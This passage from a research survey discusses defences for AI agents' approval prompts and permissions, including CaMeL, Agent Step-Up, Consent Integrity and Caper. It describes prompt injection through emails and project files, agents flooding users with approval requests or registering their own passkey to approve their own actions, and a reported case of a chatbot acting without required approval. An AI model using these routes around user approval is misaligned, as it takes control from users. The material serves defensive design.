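*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar limit to a single task. A model predicts what access the task will need before the coding agent has read any of the project's files, and the harness sets that prediction as the maximum. Text planted in the project therefore cannot influence the prediction, although the prediction can still be wrong.

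### Claims that come from tool servers

A harness can make a manifest's limits true by enforcing them, but it usually can't ensure that a tool's name and description are accurate. MCP tools may come from large companies or independent developers, and Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies that the names and descriptions fully describe what the tools do.

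The hints that servers attach to their tools are also unverified. If a server marks a tool as not destructive and the harness turns that into the sentence "This tool does not delete anything," the prompt presents the server's claim as if it were a system-generated description.

Having a model interpret the descriptions does not remove the problem. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting something, and compared its answers with labels from three people. On 100 tools not used to refine the classifier's instructions, it matched the main action for 90.0% and the complete set of actions for 69.0%. When Yan simulated a user who never allows a certain kind of action, the classifier's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that this rule should have stopped.

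The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so results would probably be better on ordinary ones. But the three people, like the classifier, worked from the tools' names, descriptions and input formats without running them. If a server's descriptions were inaccurate, the people and the classifier could agree on a wrong answer.

### How CaMeL keeps track of data

An agent with permission to send email can send anything to anyone. MiniScope does not guard against a call that stays within a granted scope but has the wrong recipient, and neither does a manifest. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) checks the data that goes into each call.

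CaMeL comes from a Google DeepMind paper. Willison (2025) welcomed the paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. CaMeL extends his own earlier proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), to divide an assistant's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of CaMeL fit together.

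In CaMeL, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program in a restricted version of Python. This model does not receive the contents of emails or documents. A quarantined model reads those and returns data in a requested form, such as an email address, but it cannot use any tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the results.

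This division protects the plan. If an email contains the sentence "forward all messages to this address," the quarantined model may read it but cannot add a step to the program. The email can still affect the data, because it might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

CaMeL attaches a label, called a capability, to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values takes on their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a small program that allows or denies the call and returns a reason.

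*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the interpreter so that a value keeps its label when one agent passes it to another. If the second agent's call needs approval, the system still has a record of where the value came from.

### Sending a document to an address found in an email

Suppose the charity's director writes, "Send the survey summary to the address in Amira's latest email." Amira works for a partner organisation. The privileged model writes a plan with four steps, and the interpreter runs it:

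1. It fetches Amira's latest email and labels the text as untrusted, because it came from outside.
2. It gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns `amira@partner.example`. The interpreter labels this address as derived from the email.
3. It opens the summary and labels it as a file from the reports folder that only the charity's staff may read.
4. It prepares to send the email and passes the call to the policy.

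Suppose the policy lets a document go only to people who may already read it. Amira is not on the charity's staff, so the check fails. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can respond to a sensitive action by blocking it or by asking the user to confirm. If it asks, the system has these facts to put in the prompt:

| Fact | Where the system gets it |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to send an email with an attachment. | The tool call |
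| The attachment is the survey summary from the reports folder. | The call and the file's label |
| The recipient is `amira@partner.example`. | The call |
| The address came from the text of an email. | The address's label |
| Only the charity's staff may read the file. | The file's label |
| The policy refused because the recipient is not on that list. | The policy's reason |

Neither an OAuth page nor a manifest could provide the information in the fourth row. The agent's own reason might be "I'm sending the summary to Amira, as you asked," which is true but doesn't show the director where the address came from. If the label records the particular email as well as the kind of source, the prompt could also link to that email.

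The label does not show that the address is Amira's. If someone had planted another address in the email, the quarantined model might return that one, and only the recipient row would change. The director has to recognise the address or check it some other way. The harness could help by comparing it with the director's contacts, without using a model.

The policy also can't account for the director's intent to trust this email. She told the agent to use the address in it, but CaMeL refuses because the address is untrusted and the file is restricted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of work it completes on a set of banking tasks. If the system prompted the user instead of refusing each time, the user would have many requests to approve.

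In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose sorting actions by risk to reduce the number of prompts. Reading open data would need only a basic check. Moving a file within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if any of the data were untrusted. Sending an external email would need stronger approval, such as through a second device. The idea seems reasonable, but Tallam and Miller did not try it with users, and Amira's email would still produce a prompt.

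A label can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program takes a branch that changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the program takes that branch, the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret, but the variable keeps its public label. A prompt that relied on the label would present a revealing value as harmless. The plan for Amira's email has no such branch. For plans that do, Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose label tracking is backed by computer-checked proofs.

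The timing of a check affects what the user can see. CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so a document's destination address is available, but earlier steps have already run. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It could warn the user at the start that the plan will send a document to an address taken from an email, but it could not include the address because nobody has opened the email yet. A system could do both checks, but it would interrupt the user twice.

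### What CaMeL leaves to the user

The director might want CaMeL to always let the partner organisation receive survey summaries, but Michael and Roesner found no way for her to set this. CaMeL's policies are part of its architecture and apply to every user, and as of mid-2026 nobody had extended it to permissions that individual users set. The developer who writes the policy decides which calls fail the check, and a user can only respond when prompted.

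*Progent* (2025) gives users more influence. Its rules allow or forbid tool calls according to the tool's name and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule matches. A rule could permit emails with the survey summary only to `amira@partner.example`. That is much closer to what the director intends than a scope for sending email, and Progent can display the exact rule it will apply. Michael and Roesner note that users can also choose among three responses to a call that breaks the rules.

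But Progent can also have a language model write the rules and update them as the task proceeds. The user would then have to judge whether the model had chosen a sensible rule, as with the command prefixes that Codex proposes.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, which lets users override a policy case by case. Prudentia builds on FIDES, a design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that, like CaMeL, labels data and has fixed policies. In FIDES, untrusted text that enters the agent's conversation restricts what the agent may do from then on. Prudentia's agent is given the policies and tries to plan actions that comply with them. When it cannot, it can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data or to approve a call.

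For Amira's email, approval would mean agreeing to send this file to this address. If the director endorsed the email instead, she would be agreeing to treat its contents as trustworthy, and the agent could then use them in later steps without the same restriction. One endorsement may replace several approvals, but the director would be vouching for the text before she knew everything the agent would do with it, so a prompt for an endorsement needs to show the text itself.

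### Frequent prompts or automatic review

Michael and Roesner's survey shows how far commercial products are from these designs. They began with 30 papers and proposals from 2024 to 2026 and kept the 21 that offered permissions for individual users of tool-using agents. They then tried five products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. For each, they opened a new account, granted access to something such as a Gmail account or a folder, and gave the agent tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew the access and tested whether it was gone.

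The products tended towards two extremes. Some asked the user about action after action, which gives control but takes a lot of attention. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, asked for approval every time an action fell under a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Otherwise, the products mostly relied on review by a language model and gave little information about its decisions. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it works in, and it opened Gmail without asking.

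The Claude chatbot let users set a tool to "Always allow," "Needs approval" or "Blocked." With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

The commercial products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could only infer how they worked internally, and some may have changed since. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products allowed this to some degree.

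Yan compared rules that users set in advance with two other ways of overseeing an AI agent, in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another reviewed only the actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them. The third group set rules before starting, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

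The group that set its own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve every action and 54% for the group with the automatic reviewer. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group asked to approve every action was statistically reliable. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The main reason for the result is still clear from the counts. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw in those prompts.

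## How can a harness produce a description that users can rely on?

Even people who set their rules in advance, as in Yan's study, make most decisions at a prompt. They can decide well only if the prompt describes the action that will run. Designers of digital signatures and online payments faced the same problem before AI agents existed, and newer designs for approval prompts borrow from their solutions.

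### Signatures and payments

When someone signs a contract on a computer, the software signs a string of bits while the person looks at a page on a screen. The principle "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) requires the two to match. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, accept this as a requirement for digital signatures but object that the phrase is literally wrong, because signers see only one possible representation of the bits they sign. Two programs could display the same file differently, and the signature would be valid for both.

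Someone signing a digital document depends on the program that displays it. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy way to display documents in XML, a text format for structured data, both when someone signs them and when someone checks the signature. An agent's request for access is also data that a program has to turn into words. A designer cannot show the user the request itself, but can choose which program describes it and by what rules.

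European law applies a similar idea to online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains a requirement called dynamic linking, which applies when a bank has to authenticate a customer for a remote payment:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code that authorises the payment is specific to that amount and that payee.
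- The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering, and it can accept each code only once. Suppose the charity's director approves a €400 payment to a printing company. If someone then changes the account number, her code no longer works, whereas a code that only proved her identity would still work.

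Strong authentication, of which dynamic linking is one part, seems to reduce the fraud it was designed to prevent. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require such authentication. Payments abroad may also differ in other ways, so the rule probably does not account for the whole gap.

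Fraudsters have adapted by persuading people to authorise payments themselves. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams. The bank may show these customers the correct amount and payee, but they approve the payment because they believe a false story about its purpose. A description computed from the payment can't correct that belief.

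Payments are also easier to describe than most of what agents do. The regulation can specify two details that matter for every payment, whereas a shell command may have a dozen options and depend on files not named in it.

### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Practitioners have reported that approval text in deployed products has misdescribed the actions that users were approving. Weng proposes a property called Consent Integrity, which adapts "what you see is what you sign" to AI agents. If A is the action that will run and R(A) is the description the user sees, a system has Consent Integrity when it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

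1. Truthful rendering: trusted software computes R(A) from A itself and takes nothing from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes the facts that matter for security. These are network connections and their destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the trusted workspace.
3. Trusted path: the user sees R(A) and answers it through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer itself.
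4. Binding to execution: approval of R(A) does not allow any other action to run.

A prompt that shows the exact command `python3 setup.py` meets the condition of truthful rendering. But if the script downloads and runs a program, the prompt fails on faithfulness. The trusted software in Weng's design therefore searches the script for the same security facts.

Even an accurate description protects the user only if the harness also has a trusted path and a binding. The trusted path stops the agent from pressing the approval button itself. The binding stops the agent from substituting another file path once the user has approved one.

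Weng gives two reasons why this is harder for agents than for documents. First, when an agent describes its own prompts, the description comes from the program that the user is supposed to be checking. Second, the action that reaches the operating system is a low-level event, such as starting a program or opening a connection, which software has to translate into terms a person can understand.

No software can translate every such event. For example, an analyser often cannot work out what a compiled program's machine instructions will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker version of the property, relative to a particular analyser, D. The prompt must show every relevant fact that D can reliably extract. If D cannot classify an action, the prompt must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk.

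This version is meant to prevent "silent approval bypasses", in which a security-relevant action runs after the user approves a prompt that neither showed the relevant fact nor gave a warning. The harness may warn that it could not inspect an action, which is better than false assurance but helps the user only if such warnings are fairly rare. Weng's prototype still let some risky commands through silently, and it marked most ordinary ones as uninspectable.

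The prototype also implements only part of the definition. It analyses actions, draws descriptions and binds approvals to actions, but it assumes that the trusted path exists. It also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the checking software, which a sandbox would have to ensure.

### A trusted path in the browser

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a trusted path for agents that operate a web browser. Because a website writes the labels on its buttons, their software reads the form that the agent is about to submit instead of relying on the labels. It extracts the destination, recipient, amount and any file. The browser shows these on a card in its own interface, outside the page, where the website's code cannot alter them. The most prominent button refuses the action.

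The software also checks whether the user's instruction mentioned the recipient and the amount. If the director asks the agent to pay €400 to an account she names, both match. If she asks it to "pay the printer's invoice," her instruction contains neither, so the card warns her about a payment she wanted. Irshad and colleagues accept that this check will sometimes warn needlessly and sometimes miss a mismatch, because the card still shows the true details.

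When the request leaves the browser, the software compares the kind of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount with what the user approved, and stops the request if any of them has changed. These checks are enough for most payments, but they would miss a change to the text of a message.

### Turning a call into a descriptor

Kodathala and colleagues' design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), ties the approval to every argument of a call. A gateway on a separate computer stands between the agent and any tool that can do something consequential. The gateway, instead of the harness, describes the request and carries it out, and the agent cannot reach the gateway's settings or credentials.

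The gateway receives a tool call, q = (tool, args, ctx). Here tool is the name of the tool, args are the arguments, and ctx is the context, which includes the user, the session, the agent, the time and the claimed origin of the request. The gateway then computes two things:

Δ = Canon(q)

h = H(JCS(Δ))

Canon is a set of rules that puts the call into a standard form. The result is the effect descriptor Δ, a complete record of what the gateway will do. JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, defines one fixed way to write that record as text. H is the hash function SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so h, the hash of the JCS text, serves as a fingerprint of Δ.

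Canon standardises what the request refers to. It turns a relative file path into a full one, puts email addresses in lower case, and reduces a web address to its protocol, host, port and path. It splits a shell command into a list of separate arguments, so that the boundaries between them are unambiguous later.

JSON, a common format for structured data, allows the same record to list its fields in different orders, and each version would have a different hash. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* explains that hashing and signing need data in an invariant format. JCS achieves this partly by sorting the fields.

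Small departures from the scheme can cause mismatched fingerprints. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses a similar fingerprint but writes fractional numbers as the programming language Python does. Kodathala and colleagues tried five such numbers and found that three would hash differently in a checker written in another language. This error is safe because the checker would refuse a valid approval rather than accept a false one.

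Suppose the agent at the charity is working in the folder /shared/survey and wants to send the survey summary to Amira. Its request might change like this:

| Part of the request | As the agent submits it | In the descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` | `send_email`, in the class "send" |
| Recipient | `Amira@Partner.example` | `amira@partner.example` |
| Attachment | `../reports/summary.pdf` | `/shared/reports/summary.pdf` |
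| Explanation | "I'm sending the summary to Amira, as you asked." | Left out |

The full path shows the director which folder the file comes from, so she doesn't have to work it out. The explanation is never part of Δ, so the agent can reword it without affecting the hash or the trusted part of the prompt.

Each tool also declares the arguments it accepts and their types. The gateway refuses a call that contains an undeclared argument, and it allows at most one amount and one currency per call. If a tool lacks this declaration, the gateway always asks the user and points out that the declaration is missing.

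Because the gateway is in a separate location, its descriptor may not identify the file that a path leads to. A path can lead to a link that points to a file elsewhere, and the gateway follows such links only when it carries out the action on its own computer. If the files are on the director's laptop, the descriptor would contain the full path but not necessarily the link's destination.

### From descriptor to approval

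An approval in ASU takes six steps:

1. The agent sends a call to the gateway, with an explanation if it has one.
2. The gateway computes Δ and h and checks its policy, which allows the call, refuses it or requires approval.
3. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier for the waiting request.
4. The user opens the gateway's own page on a phone and sees a card drawn from Δ.
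5. If the user agrees, the phone signs the approval with a passkey, a cryptographic key held by the user's device.
6. The agent repeats the request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ.

The phone signs a value computed from h and a few other items:

c = H(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))

The tag names the format, id identifies the request, and n is a random number that the gateway uses once. The last item, g, is the hash of the user's standing permission, or empty if the user has not given one.

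Because the gateway executes its stored copy, the agent cannot change the request after the user has seen it. If the agent sends different arguments in the last step, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. This extends dynamic linking to the whole request. The extra computation takes a few milliseconds, so the main drawback is the time required of the user.

The phone provides the trusted path, since the agent has no access to it. Kodathala and colleagues found that a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer did about as well, but their experiments did not include tampering with that computer's display. A phone is more useful if the computer may be compromised, or if someone else needs to verify the approval later from its signature.

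ASU also limits how often the agent can ask. The standard policy allows one waiting card per session and blocks an agent after three refusals, which gives a persistent agent fewer chances to catch a tired user. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a fallible approver, a flood of requests succeeded every time without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them.

### What the card shows

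Trusted software generates the whole card from Δ, except for one box that holds the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues published a sample card for an email that would go to two addresses, only one of which the user had named. The card's title lists both addresses. Below it are a note with the number of recipients, every argument with its type, the user and session, and the hash.

Another line gives the user's own turn in the conversation as the origin of the request and labels this as the agent's claim, which the gateway has not verified. Trusted software can print that line accurately without knowing whether the claim is true. Other prompts could usefully do the same, because they often have to repeat claims made only by the agent or a tool server.

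Six rules govern the drawing of a card:

- Text values appear in quotation marks and every value has a type, so the word "true" looks different from the setting true.
- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, and the gateway checks each for first-time use.
- Argument names chosen by the agent appear only in a separate section, each with the prefix `arg.`, and never as headings of the card.
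- Characters that would not show up on the screen become visible markers, and long values are shortened, with a warning and a button to expand them.
- The card flags any command that hands code directly to an interpreter, as `python -c` does.
- The agent's explanation is collapsed until the user opens it, and its label marks it as untrusted.

The rule about argument names keeps the agent's words distinct from the gateway's. If the card printed the agent's argument names in the same style as its own headings, a user could mistake the agent's wording for a finding by the gateway.

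Listing every target in the title keeps a recipient from appearing only in a field that the user does not think to check. This works well for an email to two addresses, but few users would read to the end of a title that listed forty, so a count of recipients becomes more useful as the list grows.

Two different descriptors should also never produce the same card. A card that gave only a payee's name would break this rule, because two accounts can belong to people with the same name. The programmers check the rule with a property test, which typically generates many examples automatically and looks for one that breaks it. Passing the test is good evidence that the rule holds, but the test cannot cover every possible request.

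A difference on the card may also be too small for a person to notice. The card prints the hash, so any two requests differ at least there, but hardly anyone would compare two 64-character strings. Users tell requests apart by the title, the recipients and the amounts.

Collapsing the explanation encourages users to read the computed facts first. It also hides the card's only text about why the agent wants to act, so a user puzzled by a request has to expand the explanation or return to the conversation.

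### Standing permissions with fixed arguments

The card's "allow similar" option creates a standing permission. The gateway builds this permission from the descriptor that the user approved, so the agent does not choose its scope. By default, every argument keeps its approved value. The permission can allow different values only for amounts, up to a stated maximum, and for text, up to a stated length. Recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses always stay fixed.

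Suppose the director approves €80 for the printing company and ticks the option. The permission might cover five more payments of up to €80 each to the same account, with a limit on the total. It would apply to one tool and one session, and it would expire. The phone signs the hash of these terms along with the approval, so the agent cannot extend them afterwards.

Codex's command prefixes, by contrast, leave everything after the first few words open. With ASU's permissions, the user only has to consider the fields that the card lists as free, but such narrow permissions cover fewer later requests and save fewer prompts.

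The European payment rules allow broader permissions than ASU does, because their article on trusted beneficiaries sets no maximum amount. A customer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip strong authentication for later payments to that payee, though it must still monitor payments for fraud. ASU always caps the amount, and its standard policy requires new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if an existing permission would otherwise cover the next action.

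Free text is the weak point. If the director allowed similar emails to Amira, the address would stay fixed, but the agent could write anything in the message, including donors' bank details, up to the maximum length. A length limit makes sense for a payment's reference line but gives little protection for an email.

### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches mathematical models of security protocols for attacks across any number of sessions. In their model, the agent is an adversary that chooses every call and explanation and sees everything the gateway returns. Tamarin verified that whenever the gateway executes Δ under an approval, the user has already approved Δ for that request.

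This result depends on three assumptions. The researchers removed each of them in turn, and each time Tamarin found a way for the guarantee to fail:

| Assumption | What can happen without it | What remains true |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides from the trusted part of the card. | The user approves an action that differs from the explanation they relied on. | The signature matches the action that runs. |
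| Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey. | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own requests. | One approval allows at most one execution. |
| The approval page shows the request that the phone signs. | The user sees one request and signs another. | The signature matches the action that runs. |

The first assumption matters most for the agent's explanation. Suppose the explanation mentions a small payment to a known supplier, while the card above it correctly shows a large payment to someone else. A user who reads only the explanation and agrees produces a valid signature for the large payment. The gateway then executes the payment the phone signed, which the user never meant to approve.

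Kodathala and colleagues also modelled a design in which the agent writes the whole card, and the results follow the same pattern. The signature still matches the action, but there is no longer a guarantee about what the user approved. A user who reads only the agent's explanation is effectively in this position, even if the gateway carefully produces the rest of the card.

If something goes wrong after a user signs an approval, anyone with the user's public key can confirm that the user's device signed that exact request, but the signature doesn't show which part of the card the user read. A company that treated the signature as proof of informed consent could leave a misled user with the loss, much as customers bear most of the losses when fraudsters trick them into making a transfer.

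The assumption about the approval page is needed because passkey devices do not display what they sign. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, does not specify such a display. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, adds one for payments. The browser itself shows the payment details, in a way that a malicious website cannot bypass, and includes them in the data that the passkey signs.

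The user then has to trust the browser instead of the page, and the browser is a smaller and better-tested target than all the websites that take payments. But the draft covers only payments. A request to delete a folder or send a document would need its own standard format before a browser could show it the same way.

The model also leaves out the text that a standing permission lets the agent vary, so the proof does not cover the contents of the emails to Amira. It assumes that different requests always produce different cards, and the property test is the only evidence for this.

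### Who draws the prompt in existing runtimes

Many developers build agents with a runtime, a ready-made kit that contains much of the harness. In the autumn of 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google ADK. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model, so that a real model's behaviour would not affect the results, and examined the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

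Most of the runtimes do not display the approval prompt themselves. When one pauses for approval, it typically passes the tool's name and arguments to the developer's program, which determines what the user sees. The developer can show every argument, show only a few, or ask the model for a summary. Two products built on the same runtime can therefore have prompts of very different quality.

Of the runtimes compared, only OpenClaw included a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of values. The smolagents runtime had no built-in approval step. These findings about display come from reading code and documentation, because there was no standard card to measure the others against.

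MCP's Python kit, also among the ten, lets a tool server ask the user a question through a feature called elicitation. The kit passes the server's message to the harness unchanged. Unless the harness adds its own description, the user sees only the server's wording, with no description computed from the action. Under the standard, servers are to ask sensitive questions through a different mode, which opens a web page.

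The audit could measure binding more directly. It covered two separate approval mechanisms for some runtimes, and it was able to test eight mechanisms in all:

- Three kept the approved action fixed. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for instance, rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ from those the user approved.
- Google ADK refused mismatched approvals, but anyone able to edit its saved sessions could still change the arguments.
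- In the other four, something other than the user could change the action after approval through the runtime's normal interfaces.

For those four, even a developer who designed a perfect card could not guarantee to the user that the action it shows is the one that will run. None of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

The results describe what a developer gets by default. Kodathala and colleagues note that a careful team can close several of the gaps by displaying the arguments properly, making each approval valid only once and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. They also prepared test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but did not run them, so the audit does not measure how well those products bind an approval to the action that follows.

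## What can an accurate description leave out?

A harness can show the user an exact command and run only that command, and the user may still not know which files it will delete. Many commands, such as `python3 setup.py`, run instructions stored in another file, and those instructions can differ between projects.

### One command in two projects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The tool `make` follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile, so `make clean` does whatever that file lists under "clean", and the second `make` builds the program. In one project, "clean" deletes only `build/`, a folder that `make` can produce again, but in another it deletes the source code in `src/` and the project's history in `.git/`.

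An approval prompt that shows the exact command would look the same in both projects. It would meet Weng's condition of truthful rendering but leave out the fact that should decide whether the user approves. In this case, the user could find that fact by opening the Makefile. But a Makefile can also call a script that calls a second script, or start a compiled program, which few people could read.

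Commands that appear only to read files can have the same problem. Joshi treats a version-control command such as `git status` as read-only only after four checks, because a project's own settings could otherwise make it start another program. A description of an upload command may leave out what data is being sent. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that the same upload command can be harmless or catastrophic depending on that data.

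*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the text of commands but missed their effects, and in 31, an approval prompt gave the user too little information. People tend to report things that go wrong, so these counts don't show how often an ordinary prompt leaves out something important.

### Running the command first

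Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, finds out what a command does by running it in a sandbox that it can restore:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox, which contains the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command and records the programs that start, the files they read or change, their attempts to reach the network, and their output. The agent does not see the output yet.
3. It reduces this record to a short effects report.
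4. An approver reads the report along with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the approver's reason.

The full record would be useless in a prompt because most of it covers routine events such as loading system libraries. In one set of tests, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes and the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report includes lasting changes to files, connection attempts, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, it shows the lines that changed. For a connection attempt, it lists the files the same program had read beforehand, since the program may have been trying to send their contents. It also gives the number of events left out, so the approver knows how much it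 covers.

One tested command was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a check on a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and tried to contact three addresses, and the approver blocked the command.

Fixed rules produce the whole effects report, so it is a system-generated description, and a harness could put it in an approval prompt. For `make clean && make`, the prompt would list the deletion of `src/` and `.git/` in one project and of `build/` in the other. The sandbox adds only about half a second to a command that the approver allows, but a slow command would have to finish before the user saw the prompt.

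### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

To test Caper, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each, the user asks for an ordinary job, such as formatting the code, and names the tool to use. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful step is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same files, request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. Without the twins, an approver that refused everything would have looked perfect.

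Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. One, from *CARE* (2026), uses fixed rules to check a command before it runs and passes unclear cases to a model. Another, YoloFS, from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and shows the agent a summary after each command.

| System | Basis for the decision | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
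|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE | Text of the command | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Rules and the visible transcript | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | File changes, which the agent reviews afterwards | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | Effects, before the changes become final | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With the other three systems, all models that screen requests for safety, 62.7% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The clearest evidence that seeing the effects reduced harm comes from a comparison inside Claude Code. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, with the same agent and approver model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

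The figure for YoloFS probably makes it look worse than it would be in normal use. YoloFS keeps all changes provisional until a user reviews and accepts them, and Wu and colleagues counted the harm before any such review. A careful user could still have rejected some of the changes.

The test also suited Caper, because every harm was a change to a local file, which a sandbox can record and reverse. But Caper also did best on SABER, a collection of 682 tasks by other researchers that includes leaked credentials and unwanted network traffic. There, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the existing systems. However, Caper reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% with no approval at all to 48.6%.

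### What the approver needed to know

The approver in these tests was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and no person read the effects reports. The results therefore show that the reports contained enough information for a good decision, but not that a user would make one.

Wu and colleagues also varied what the approver received. When it received only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They then added effects predicted by a model that had read the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the approver blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The difference in harm between predicted and observed effects was four tasks, too few to mean much, but the difference in mistaken refusals was very large. With predicted effects,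 the approver could not determine whether a tool was safe, and it usually refused.

The level of detail also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and all of the increase came from tools that overwrote files. A list of files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwritten file only as a change in size, and many legitimate commands change files. With the changed lines included, the report for one task left little doubt, because it showed that a website deployment tool had replaced the code in `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`.

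A weaker approver model benefited less from the same reports. It blocked 4.9% of safe twins, down from 53.9% without the reports, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The reports seem to have worked more as reassurance than as warning for this model. A user who skims a report might react the same way.

### Decoding a command without running it

A harness can also analyse a command without executing anything, as Weng's prototype for Consent Integrity does. The prototype removes padding, undoes encodings that hide part of the text, and fills in variables. It then searches the command, and any script the command runs, for the security facts that Consent Integrity requires a prompt to show. It also records which files came from the internet, so if the agent downloads a program and later runs it, the prompt shows that the code was downloaded.

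The prototype reads the text without running anything, so the check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and cannot cause harm. The drawback is that it has to detect a danger from the text alone. It marks anything it cannot analyse as uninspectable.

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by other people. The first was GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, from which Weng produced 1,330 commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them. The prompt would name a specific danger for 405 commands, but would only label another 792 uninspectable. The user would not have seen a prompt for the remaining 133.

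These 133 commands vary in seriousness. Eighty-five write to temporary folders, and eight make changes as minor as creating a folder. Another 19 write project files that become dangerous only if something uses them later, when the prototype should get a second chance to catch them. The last 21 are clear misses, such as text editors that can start other programs.

The second collection, tldr-pages, contains examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of the collection's 28,798 commands as uninspectable and would have asked the user to approve 95.9% of the total. Some of these prompts would be justified, since normal use includes deleting files. The collection covers 6,503 programs, many of which a typical developer never uses, so the rate in daily work would probably be lower. Even so, if a harness asked about most unfamiliar commands, its user would soon start approving them without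 reading them.

### The list of trusted programs

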